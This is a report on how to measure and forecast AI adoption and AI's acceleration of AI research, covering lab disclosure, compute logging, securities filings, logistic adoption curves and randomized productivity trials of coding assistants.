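*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to collect that breakdown. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used and the type of work, then publish the totals by category and have them audited. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same log would show how much computing power a company's own agents use.

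Anthropic's three proposed measurements also include the allocation of computing power. The company considers this one of the inputs to AI research that outsiders can verify most easily, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

These metrics could still give forecasters little warning of a speed-up in progress. Chan and colleagues note that AI might do nearly all of a lab's research while progress is held back by one activity that humans still do, such as choosing the direction. The metrics would then show high automation even though progress had not accelerated much. When AI took over that last activity, progress could speed up greatly while the metrics barely changed. This is a good reason for labs to publish measures of the pace of progress alongside measures of use.

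### Obstacles and possible remedies

Trade secrecy restricts the publication of internal figures the most. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the company's pace of progress, but METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

Labs can reasonably keep some information secret, but not all of it. Chan and colleagues consider staff surveys low in sensitivity because rivals learn little from them, whereas a breakdown of computing power reveals a company's resources and research productivity. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the current norm that outside evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. Under the opposite default, the company would have to justify each omission.

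Labs can protect sensitive figures by publishing ranges or delaying publication, though both make the data less useful. A range needs a lower and an upper bound, and Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research gave only an upper one. Delays matter more when adoption is changing quickly. In JetBrains' surveys, Claude Code's share of developers more than doubled between January and mid-2026, so a forecaster using the January data in mid-2026 would have had less than half the current figure. Old data are still good enough for scoring past forecasts and estimating trends.

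Customer privacy is easier to protect, because forecasters need totals rather than the contents of conversations. Totals can still identify a customer when a category is small. If only one hospital in a country uses a product, a table of use by country and industry would reveal that hospital's use. Statistical offices deal with this by merging or suppressing small cells, and AI companies could do the same. Tracking how staff spend their time raises a separate privacy problem, because even a company that published only averages would have to monitor individuals to produce them.

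Selective reporting can bias figures in either direction. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, while a company trying to attract investors or customers has reason to overstate it. Agreeing in advance on which fields to publish makes it harder for companies to pick flattering numbers, but outsiders also need to check the numbers. For Anthropic's measurements, Park writes that auditors could rerun the company's classifier on a random sample of its computing jobs, and that a third party or another company's model could check the AI judge that grades research for autonomy.

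METR's Frontier Risk Report is a precedent for outside access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public evidence and could decide which of it to disclose, but had no editorial control over the report. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI between February and April 2026. When one outside organisation runs a survey, everyone answers the same questions, which isn't the case when companies run their own.

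Publishing a number can also change behaviour. If managers set a target for AI-authored code, engineers can reach it by having agents write code that nobody needs. Reporting the total amount of code and the number of completed tasks would make this easier to spot. Companies have more reason to game a figure when regulators rely on it. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic logging method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That is far too small to hide the drop in their illustration, where research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%.

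Differences in definitions may be the hardest obstacle for outsiders to see. Park reports that in August 2026, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, led 26% of it and did none of it fully autonomously. Three companies in identical positions could each report a different one of these figures as their degree of automation. Common definitions would have to fix the categories, the unit of work and the method of grading. For code, Chan and colleagues point to a standard proposed by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, for labelling which parts AI generated.

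When companies refuse to publish their own figures, a government or another trusted body could collect them confidentially and release industry-wide statistics. Chan and colleagues recommend this for data on computing power, computing's share of research spending, and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. METR (2025) similarly plans to combine its assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the industry.

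Pooling works badly with few companies. If two take part, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own. An average can also mislead forecasters who care most about the fastest company. If AI leads 10% of the research at three labs and 50% at a fourth, the average is only 20%. Publishing the highest value without naming the company would help, although competitors might guess which one it was.

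### What laws and securities filings add

The main duties in the new AI laws don't produce adoption data. California's SB 53, as Chan and colleagues quote it, requires each large frontier developer to describe its approach to "managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". A company can do this without revealing how many employees use the models or for what share of their work.

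New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits concern safety, but the auditors could in principle check usage figures too.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act, mainly in documenting models and managing their risks. The Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used in training. It also lists the number of registered users among the criteria regulators use to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk, but this does not oblige companies to publish regular figures.

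The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large US employers to report layoffs, hiring and retraining due to AI. Those figures would show what employers believe AI has done to jobs rather than how much their staff use it. An employer whose entire staff used AI every day would have nothing to report if it had not laid off, hired or retrained anyone as a result.

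Forecasters can learn more from securities filings, which companies have good reason to write carefully because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on 26 October. Citing the filing, the investment research firm Sacra reports that 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000 provided 74% of revenue over the previous year, while about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. Revenue therefore mostly tracks what the large customers do, even though smaller customers make up nearly all of the customer count.

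According to Rijo, the prospectus also shows that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Spending is an uncertain measure of use when prices change. Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who switched models and spent the same amount could complete 1.67 times as many tasks (1/0.6), and a customer who spent a quarter less could still complete 25% more.

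Some statements in the filing describe growth without giving a level. Anthropic writes that adoption of Cowork "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". The comparison ranks the two products' early growth, but a forecaster would need the number of users at that point to build a baseline.

Headline financial figures are an even less direct measure of adoption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to Anthropic's rising share price, which increased the accounting value of notes it had issued, and calculates that its cash flow for the half-year was positive.

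A prospectus can still include information about internal use that matters to investors. In a passage Cotra quotes, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, days before METR published its assessment. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making AI-driven research the core of the business plan, with Anthropic expecting to fall behind its rivals if it fails. If investors come to value the company on that basis, they will have their own reasons to ask how much of the research AI does.

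## Combining the sources into a baseline and a forecast

Until AI companies publish more, forecasters have to build baselines from existing surveys, code counts and usage reports. The steps below use the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI as a running example.

1. Fix the question and the population. The population here is all hours worked by employed US adults aged 18 to 64. An hour counts if the person used generative AI during it, so an agent running overnight adds nothing.
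2. Choose one lead series, the one that comes closest to the question. The Real-Time Population Survey asks about hours of use, covers the whole country and appears every quarter.
3. Mark the breaks. The survey's researchers first put the share for late 2024 at 1.3% to 5.4%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, note that a later version gave 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Growth should be measured from the later version.
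4. Correct errors of known size. Averaging six Census Bureau surveys, for instance, removes the differences between panels of firms. Nobody knows how far workers misjudge their hours with AI, so that error belongs in the range instead.
5. Use other sources as checks, and don't average them in. The late-2025 figures of 18% of firms, 41% of workers and 78% of the labour force average 46%, which is not the share of any population.
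6. State a range.
7. Fix the date of the next update and the rule that will settle the forecast.

The last three steps matter because even a good lead series is noisy. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, and that it assisted in 6.3% of working hours. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the same survey's results, shows 40.5% and 5.3% for August. Two random samples of 3,200 workers would rarely differ by more than 2.4 points by chance alone, so the 4.7-point fall in the share of workers using it probably has another cause. The paid online panel may have supplied a different mix of people, or use may really have declined.

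The other sources make a real decline less likely. The Census Bureau's rate rose from 19.8% in the survey ending 3 May to an average of 23.3% over the 12 weeks to 4 October, and the St. Louis Fed describes a steady rise in the share of businesses paying for AI. Firms could be adopting AI while their staff use it less, but a real fall of a sixth in three months would be surprising. A reasonable baseline for mid-2026 is the average of the two readings, 5.8%, with a range of 5% to 7%. The range is a judgement that covers both readings and leaves more room above them than below, because the other sources show adoption rising.

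Small groups need much wider ranges. For workers in life, physical and social science, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of work hours assisted by generative AI at 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. A forecaster using only the first two figures would have reported a fourfold rise in six months.

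ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey* archive keeps the series as they stood on earlier dates, so a rule for resolving the forecast can use the average of the four quarters of 2027 as ALFRED shows it on 31 March 2028. Later revisions then won't change the result. The rule also needs a fallback in case the survey stops.

### The logistic curve and the UK figures

UK businesses' use of AI doubled from 16% in early 2025 to 32% in early 2026. Two more doublings would bring it to 128%, so growth has to slow. Forecasters often model the slowdown with the logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S:

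$$p(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \exp(-r(t - t_0))}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the adoption rate at time $t$, and $K$ is the ceiling that adoption approaches. The growth rate $r$ sets how steeply the curve climbs, and $t_0$ is the date when adoption reaches half of $K$.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic curve in 1838 to describe population growth. The economist Zvi Griliches made it a standard tool of diffusion research in 1957 by fitting it to the spread of hybrid corn seed among American farmers. He let the ceiling and speed of adoption differ between regions and attributed much of the difference to how profitable the seed was in each.

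The curve follows from a simple assumption about how technologies spread:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = r\,p\left(1 - \frac{p}{K}\right)$$

New adoption is slow at first because few users exist for others to learn from, and slow at the end because few potential users remain.

To project from two surveys a year apart, divide adopters by the potential adopters who remain, $p/(K-p)$. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100%, it was 16/84, or 0.190, in 2025 and 32/68, or 0.471, in 2026, a factor of 2.47. Another year at that factor brings it to 1.163, and

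$$p = 100\% \times \frac{1.163}{1 + 1.163} \approx 54\%$$

With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio of adoption to the remaining gap below the ceiling rises from 16/44 to 32/28, a factor of 3.14. Multiplying by the same factor again gives a ratio of 3.59, which corresponds to adoption of 60% × 3.59/4.59, or about 47%. A straight-line projection gives 48%.

| Assumption | Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
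|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 100% | 54% | 74% | 95% |
| Logistic curve, ceiling of 60% | 47% | 55% | 59% |
| Straight line | 48% | 64% | 96% |

The two curves are 7 points apart after one year and 36 points apart by 2030. Two surveys aren't enough to determine which curve is right, because the curve has three unknowns and each survey gives only one equation. For any ceiling above 32%, some $r$ and $t_0$ will make the curve pass exactly through both points. UK adoption had passed its midpoint by the 2026 survey if the ceiling is 60%, but reaches it around the end of 2026 if the ceiling is 100%.

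A third survey would help less than one might hope. If the 2027 result is $p_3$ per cent, the three points together imply a ceiling of

$$K = \frac{1{,}024}{64 - p_3}$$

also in per cent. A result of 49% would imply a ceiling of 68%. But a random sample of 3,500 businesses has a margin of error of about 1.7 points at that level, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 61% to 77%, even if the first two surveys were exact.

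The Census Bureau's supplement gives better evidence on the ceiling because it asks non-adopters for their reasons. A firm that sees no use for AI in its work may never adopt it, while a firm that is waiting for a cheaper product probably will. The ceiling can also move, which a curve with a fixed $K$ cannot represent. The St. Louis Fed describes use as "widespread but shallow", with fewer than half of workers using generative AI in most occupations and tasks. Better tools or pressure from colleagues could lead many of the others to start using it.

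Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to check that the two UK surveys measured the same thing. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade describes the survey behind the 32% as a second wave that revisits the same topics, which suggests the two are comparable but doesn't establish that the questions were identical. The department also tested how respondents understood the questions and ran a pilot, either of which could have led to new wording. The forecaster also has to compare the definition of AI, the minimum business size and the weights.

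Small differences between surveys can change the forecast substantially. If the 2026 questionnaire would have found 20% in 2025 instead of 16%, next year's projection with a ceiling of 100% falls from 54% to 47%. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 60% has the same effect.

### Firms' stated plans as a forecast

A simpler aid needs no curve: the share of firms that tell the Census Bureau they expect to use AI within six months.

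Firms' plans were a good forecast for the first half of 2025, when actual use matched the roughly 9% that firms had planned. A forecast of no change would have been less accurate, since Allen reports that use rose 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of only about 5.7% in September 2024.

The 2026 record is a little less clear. In the winter of 2025–26, firms expected a use rate of 22% by May to July. Actual use probably passed that level near the deadline or soon after, judging by the May and autumn rates above. The Census Bureau reported expected rates between 20% and 23% from December to May, so firms' plans in early May implied at most 23% by early November. The first two surveys after the October change of name found 24.2% and 25.0%, so the plans were at least one or two points too low. Assuming no change from May's 19.8% would have given a forecast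 four or five points too low.

Most firms that expect to use AI already use it, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. Comparing the predicted change in adoption with the actual change is a harder test. In May, firms' plans implied a rise of no more than about 3 percentage points, and the actual rise was 4 to 5.

Matching totals also don't show that firms carried out their plans, because some may have dropped theirs while an equal number adopted AI without planning to. The Bureau contacts each firm every 12 weeks, so it could compare a firm's plans with the same firm's answer 24 weeks later.

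Firms' stated plans are most useful for forecasting AI use in industries that differ from the national trend. In May 2026, about 39% of finance and insurance firms expected to use AI within six months, compared with 33.9% that already did. In retail, the figures were about 17% and 14%. Forecasters can check both industries' expectations against the surveys from early November, allowing for the new name in the question.

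### How forecasters use adoption data

Murphy and colleagues run a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy for the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2025 they asked the panel what share of US working hours generative AI would assist. The median forecasts were 4% at the end of 2025, 8% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. For 2030, a quarter of the experts forecast more than 30% and a quarter forecast less than 9%. The median member of the public expected 10%.

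The question gave the panel a faulty baseline. It put the share in September 2024 at 2%, a figure from an early draft of the research, but the revised estimate for late 2024 is 4.1%. Reaching the panel's forecast of 18% by the end of 2030 takes ninefold growth from 2%, or about 42% a year, compared with about 27% a year from 4.1%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 matched the level the revised series had already reached a year earlier. If the panellists were thinking in growth rates, the correct baseline would have raised their 2030 forecast to 37%. The question also quoted a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, whose midpoint is 3.35%, so different panellists may have started from different figures.

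Later data don't yet show whether the 8% forecast for 2027 is too high. A straight line from 4.1% in November 2024 through the May 2026 reading of 6.3% reaches 8.5% in November 2027, but a line from the same start through August's 5.3% reaches only 6.2%.

Forecasters also use adoption to predict employment. The median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* puts US employment 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. One forecaster there sets the 2027 figure only slightly below the existing trend, partly because adoption is slow. They also think power users may matter as much as laggards, since power users can put competitive pressure on everyone else.

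The AI Futures Project relies more on use inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added coding uplift and revenue to the methods for estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. Earlier estimates had relied on METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and then to November 2027 in the Q2.5 update.

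Their uplift method takes its growth rate partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because the latest model was unusually far above the company's trend. They argue that exaggeration by staff has little effect on the growth rate unless the exaggeration is growing.

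That holds if staff always report, say, three times their true gain, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant 20%. The true figures would then be 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus one would have grown 56-fold, so the steady bias would make growth look slower than it was.

The November update by Lifland and colleagues depends most on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress, from which they derived a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. For the update, they then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

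| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

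The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent studies would be, because the automation levels and METR's estimate both describe the same company. METR's estimate is also imprecise, and outsiders can't see most of the key evidence behind it. If AI accounts for the same proportion of the acceleration throughout METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI's contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4.

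When a model gives an observation a 4% chance, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame their model, though they call their explanations preliminary and warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Some of their methods may err in the other direction, because several extrapolations omit further speed-up from automation. These problems don't make 2027 an unreasonable forecast, but it depends heavily on one lab's data.

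### When adoption lags capability and when it leads

In most of the economy, adoption of AI lags behind its capabilities. The experts with high forecasts of AI-assisted hours often argued that current models were already good enough, and that the remaining question was how fast organisations would build them into their work. Those with low forecasts often argued that organisations change slowly. On either view, a rise in use among retailers in 2027 would mostly reflect what models could do a year or more earlier, and a flat adoption rate would be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving.

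Adoption can be a leading indicator when the users help to produce what the forecaster wants to predict. Heavy use by AI researchers may speed up the next model, and revenue from customers pays for the computing power to train it. Early adoption can also predict wider use, as colleagues' use of Copilot CLI did at Microsoft. The forecaster should be able to name the mechanism in each case. AI use in law firms may predict use in accountancy, but it has no obvious effect on the pace of AI research.

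Some measures, such as the share of work hours assisted by AI, can fall as capability rises. One panellist asked how to count a brief that takes five hours to write but that AI can finish in 30 minutes. Suppose a lawyer with a 40-hour week spends five hours writing a brief, using AI throughout. The assisted share is 12.5%. If a better model cuts the job to half an hour and the lawyer fills the rest of the week with unassisted work, the share drops to 1.25%. August's fall in assisted hours is more likely to be noise, because the share of workers using AI fell too. It does fit this pattern in one respect, since the share of time saved barely moved, from 2.2% to 2.1%.

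### Questions that resolve badly

If a forecast doesn't specify a population, whether it proves right can depend on which population is measured. Anthropic's chief executive predicted that AI would soon do 90% of US coding, and one of the panel's experts called this prediction "a fantastic dud". But Anthropic's leaders have estimated that AI writes 90% or more of the company's own code.

| Question | Problem | Repair |
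|---|---|---|
| Will most US businesses use AI by the end of 2027? | The answer is already yes in Ramp's payment data but no in the Census Bureau's survey | Will the Census Bureau's national rate, averaged over the last six surveys of 2027, exceed 50%? If the wording changes, use the last six surveys before the change |
| Will AI assist in 10% of US working hours in 2027? | One noisy quarter could settle it, and a revision could reverse the result | Will the average of the four quarters of 2027 reach 10% in the Real-Time Population Survey, as ALFRED shows it on 31 March 2028? |
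| Will AI write 90% of code by mid-2027? | No population and no rule for attributing code | Will Anthropic attribute at least 90% of the lines merged into its production code in June 2027 to Claude, in a document published by 30 September? Void if it publishes no figure |
| Will AI have doubled the pace of AI research by mid-2027? | No lab, no baseline period, and no distinction between AI's contribution and other causes | Will METR publish a central estimate by 30 June 2027 that AI alone has at least doubled Anthropic's pace of progress relative to March 2024 to October 2025? Void if it publishes no new estimate |

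The void clauses matter when a company controls the data. If unpublished data counted as a "no", Anthropic could decide the outcome of the question about its code by not publishing the figure.

People can misread even a precisely worded question. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the share of school hours that pupils would spend with AI teaching tools because too many panellists had misread it. Researchers would catch many such misreadings if they first asked a few people to explain what an answer of 10% would mean.

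## Reading randomised experiments when most developers already use AI

An adoption baseline provides most of the inputs to the time-saved formula in the first section, but not how much time AI saves on the work people do with it. The best source for that is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to different conditions, such as working with or without an AI tool, and compare the average results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues call trials that measure what AI adds to human performance "human uplift studies" in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

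Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the assignment. But the effect of the assignment equals the effect of AI only if everyone given access in the trial uses the tool and nobody else does. And the result applies outside the trial only if the people and tasks in it resemble those left out. Both conditions become harder to meet as adoption rises.

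### When only some people take up the tool

Employers and researchers can offer a developer a tool, but they usually can't make the developer use it. The effect of the offer is therefore smaller than the effect of the tool:

*effect of being offered the tool = (share using it in the offered group − share using it in the comparison group) × effect of using it*

Suppose a coding assistant raises its users' output by 20%. If 60% of the offered group use it, that group's average output rises by 12%. If 20% of the comparison group get hold of it anyway, their average rises by 4%, and the trial shows the difference of 8%. With 70% use in one group and 50% in the other, the same assistant appears to raise output by only 4%. (All these percentages are relative to output without the tool.)

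Dividing the effect of the offer by the gap in use gives the effect of using the tool. For example, 8% divided by 0.40 is 20%. The division also magnifies chance error, so an error of 2 percentage points in the effect of the offer becomes 5 points when the gap is 40 points, and 10 points when the gap is 20. Because chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a trial with half the gap needs four times as many developers to be equally precise.

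The method also depends on three assumptions that a large sample can't guarantee. First, the offer must affect output only by changing who uses the tool. This assumption fails if managers who promote the tool also press their staff to finish more work. Second, one person's use must not change anyone else's output, as it would if colleagues had to spend time reviewing the extra code. Third, the offer must not discourage anyone from using the tool. Even if all three hold, the result applies only to people who used the tool because of the offer, not to those who would have used it anyway or those who refused it.

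The largest set of trials on professional developers dates from the early days of GitHub Copilot, when it only completed code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials that three companies had run to decide whether to adopt Copilot. The table shows the effects on completed pull requests per week, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

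| | Microsoft | Accenture | Anonymous electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Offer | Email to a random half | Email, training and encouragement from managers for a random 61% | Invitations to everyone over six weeks, in random order |
| Uptake among those offered | 8.5% after two weeks, 42.5% after reminders in February | Just over 60% after one to two months | Roughly 60% to 70% |
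| Effect of using Copilot | 27% (2% to 53%) | 18% (−19% to 55%) | 54% (−30% to 138%) |

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues also give the effect of offering Copilot, before the comparison groups got access. The offer's effect was 3.9% at Microsoft and 9.4% at Accenture, while the effects of using Copilot were 22% and 19%. Dividing the effect of the offer by the effect of use gives an average gap in use between the groups of about 18 percentage points at Microsoft and 50 at Accenture. A manager who saw only the offer's effects might wrongly conclude that Copilot was more than twice as useful at Accenture. The estimates are so noisy that none of the four effects differs clearly from zero, but they show how much uptake alone can change a result.

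The right divisor is the average gap in uptake between the two groups over the whole period in which the researchers measured output. By the end of that period, 44.2% of Microsoft's offered group had adopted Copilot, but most of those developers had signed up only in the last few weeks. Dividing 3.9% by 0.442 therefore gives an effect of about 9%, less than half the published 22%.

To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks with a wide gap in use, then averaged the three companies' results, weighting each by its precision. The combined effect was 26%, with an interval of about 6% to 46%. The manufacturer supplied three fifths of the developers but only about 6% of the weight, because its comparison lasted only a few weeks.

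Accenture had begun another trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Nobody had kept full records of who used Copilot, so Cui and colleagues had to guess how many people in the comparison group used it. On their most cautious guess, Copilot users completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a very wide margin of error. Including this trial lowers the combined effect from 26% to 21%.

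In these results, a developer counts as a Copilot user after trying it once, even if they later stopped using it. At Microsoft, newer employees were more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it. Their estimated gains were also larger, at 27% to 39% on various measures of output compared with 8% to 13% for longer-serving developers, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be partly because more of the longer-serving developers had stopped using Copilot but still counted as users.

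Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and asked for access. By January 2024, 64% of them had adopted Copilot, compared with 76% of the developers who were offered it first. With a gap of only 12 percentage points, a 26% effect from using Copilot would appear as a 3% difference between the groups.

The 26% estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since it describes a completion tool from 2022 and 2023 rather than an agent. The trial would also be hard to repeat. Nine in ten developers already use AI, so offering it to one group could raise use by ten points at most. If using AI had an effect of 20%, the difference between the groups would be only 2%, and researchers would need 16 times as many developers to detect the effect as they would if the offer raised use by 40 points.

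### When people keep tasks out of the trial

Researchers can restore a wide gap in AI use by forbidding AI on some of the work. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

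Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. People can therefore adopt a tool, keep using it and recommend it without saving any time, so a high adoption rate is weak evidence of a productivity gain.

Uptake was incomplete here too, because developers who were allowed to use AI could choose not to. Screen recordings showed them using it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. METR also found forbidden use in 3 of 54 recordings. The difference in use between the two conditions was therefore about 78 percentage points, and dividing the 19% slowdown by 0.78 suggests that tasks took around 24% longer when developers actually used AI.

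Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, the developers knew them very well, and the models were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Before the trial, fewer than half the developers had used Cursor, its main AI tool, though AI slowed those who had by a similar amount. They also note that developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part.

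That possibility became the main problem in METR's successor trial, which began in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. The design was much the same, but developers were paid $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
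|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Successor, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Successor, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Forecasters quote METR's figure as an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is the 4% and 18% reductions in time converted into speed. The intervals for both reductions include zero. The change from +19% to −18% is less certain than it looks, because the two intervals overlap and six of the original developers are missing from the second figure. The measured saving was lower for the new developers than for the returning ones, even though the new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones where AI might be expected to help more. This difference may be due to chance or to who agreed to take part.

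METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than the trial shows. A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users never joined. Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

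A hypothetical developer shows how this affects the result. Suppose the developer's work would take 100 hours without AI. Tasks worth 80 of those hours go into the trial, and AI saves 10% of the time on them. The developer withholds the other 20 hours' worth, on which AI would save 60%. The true saving is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.10 + 20 \times 0.60}{100} = \frac{8 + 12}{100} = 20\%$$

but the trial reports 10%, however many developers take part.

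The correction depends on the share of work that is missing, measured in the hours the work would take without AI. It's easy to use hours worked with AI by mistake. The withheld tasks take 8 of the developer's 80 hours with AI, so a developer checking a timesheet would say that a tenth of the work was missing. Using a tenth instead of a fifth gives a saving of 15%.

Task selection can hide only a limited part of AI's effect. If AI did the withheld fifth of the work instantly, the developer would still save only 28% of their total time. METR similarly notes that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. For the developer to reach the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported, more than 70% of the work would have to be missing from the trial. Withheld tasks alone could therefore hardly explain the difference between the two results, though the Anthropic figure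 could still be right, since it concerns different people and newer models.

AI may also save less time on the withheld tasks than developers expect. Developers choose which tasks to withhold based on how much time they expect AI to save. Those in the first trial expected a large saving, but AI slowed them down. If AI saved 20% on the withheld tasks instead of 60%, the true saving in the example would be 12%, close to the trial's reported result.

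### How pay and parallel agents affect the result

METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason developers withheld tasks, but that lower pay contributed. An hourly rate gives developers the least money per extra hour of work for submitting the tasks where AI helps most. If the developer whose task needs 2 hours with AI and 20 without submits it, there is an even chance of either, so it takes 11 hours on average, 9 more than doing it with AI outside the trial. At $50 an hour, the average payment is $550, or $61 for each extra hour. A task that takes 4 hours with AI and 5 without adds only half an hour on average and pays $225, or $450 for each extra hour.

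At the original rate of $150, the two figures are $183 and $1,350. A developer who wants at least $100 for each extra hour would have submitted both tasks at the old rate, but would submit only the second at the new one. METR cut the pay while agents were spreading among developers, so we can't tell from the data how much of the selection came from the pay cut and how much from the agents. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, since any difference between them may partly reflect which tasks developers were willing to submit.

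Some selection happened after tasks were randomly assigned. Developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand, which leaves the two groups comparable and the result right for the tasks that remain. When developers abandon the most tedious tasks in the no-AI group only, the tasks left in that group are easier than those in the AI group, so AI appears to save less time than it does, even on the tasks that developers submitted.

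Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task still takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention, so the agent saved either nothing or two thirds of the time, depending on which is counted. Participants reported their own times, and some told METR that this was hard when they switched between tasks in this way.

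Some participants also said that the finished work differed between the conditions, for example in code quality or the number of tests. If a developer uses the time saved to write better tests, the measured time does not fall. Overall, METR considers its central estimate a poor guide to the real effect on these developers.

METR has proposed several remedies, and each handles some kinds of selection better than others. Shorter trials with higher pay would make it easier for developers to accept working without AI. Researchers could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would remove much of the incentive to pick tasks. But developers who won't give up AI for half their work are even less likely to risk giving it up for all of it. The trial would also need more people, because it could no longer compare each developer's work with and without AI. Researchers could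 also set the task themselves, so that nobody can withhold it.

### When working without AI is no longer normal

Even a perfectly executed trial comparing developers with and without AI would have a problem, because few developers now work without it. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that engineers who depend on language models are slower without them than engineers were before the models existed. In the essay's hypothetical case, a task that took 8 hours in 2024 now takes 20 hours without AI.

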